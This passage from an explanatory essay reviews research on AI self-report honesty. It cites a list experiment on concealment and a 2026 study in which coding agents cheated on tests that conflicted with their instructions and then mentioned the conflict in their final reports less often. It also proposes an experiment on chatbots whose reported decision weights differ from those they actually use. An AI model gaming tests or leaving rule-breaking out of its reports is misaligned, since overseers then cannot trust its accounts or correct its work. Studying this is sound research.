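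Blandfort and Pawar also tried a list experiment, a survey method in which respondents say how many statements apply to them without revealing which ones. It made no detectable difference where direct reports had failed. This is some evidence against concealment, and it fits a learned default better than a deliberate lie.

Coding agents also tend to be less forthcoming after breaking rules. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studied 44 model versions on tasks where the tests conflicted with the instructions. By its corrected estimates, agents that hadn't cheated mentioned the conflict in about 83% of their final reports, compared with about 51% for agents that had. But an omission isn't a false statement, and some of the cheating agents may not have recognized the conflict.

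An experiment could separate the two views for numerical weights. A researcher would take two copies of a chatbot whose choices often depart from its instructed weights and train both to report their weights. The researcher would grade one copy's reports against the instructed weights and the other's against the weights it actually used. If only the first copy's reports moved towards the instructed weights while its choices stayed the same, the grading would be the cause. If both copies' reports remained equally inaccurate, poor self-knowledge would be the better explanation.
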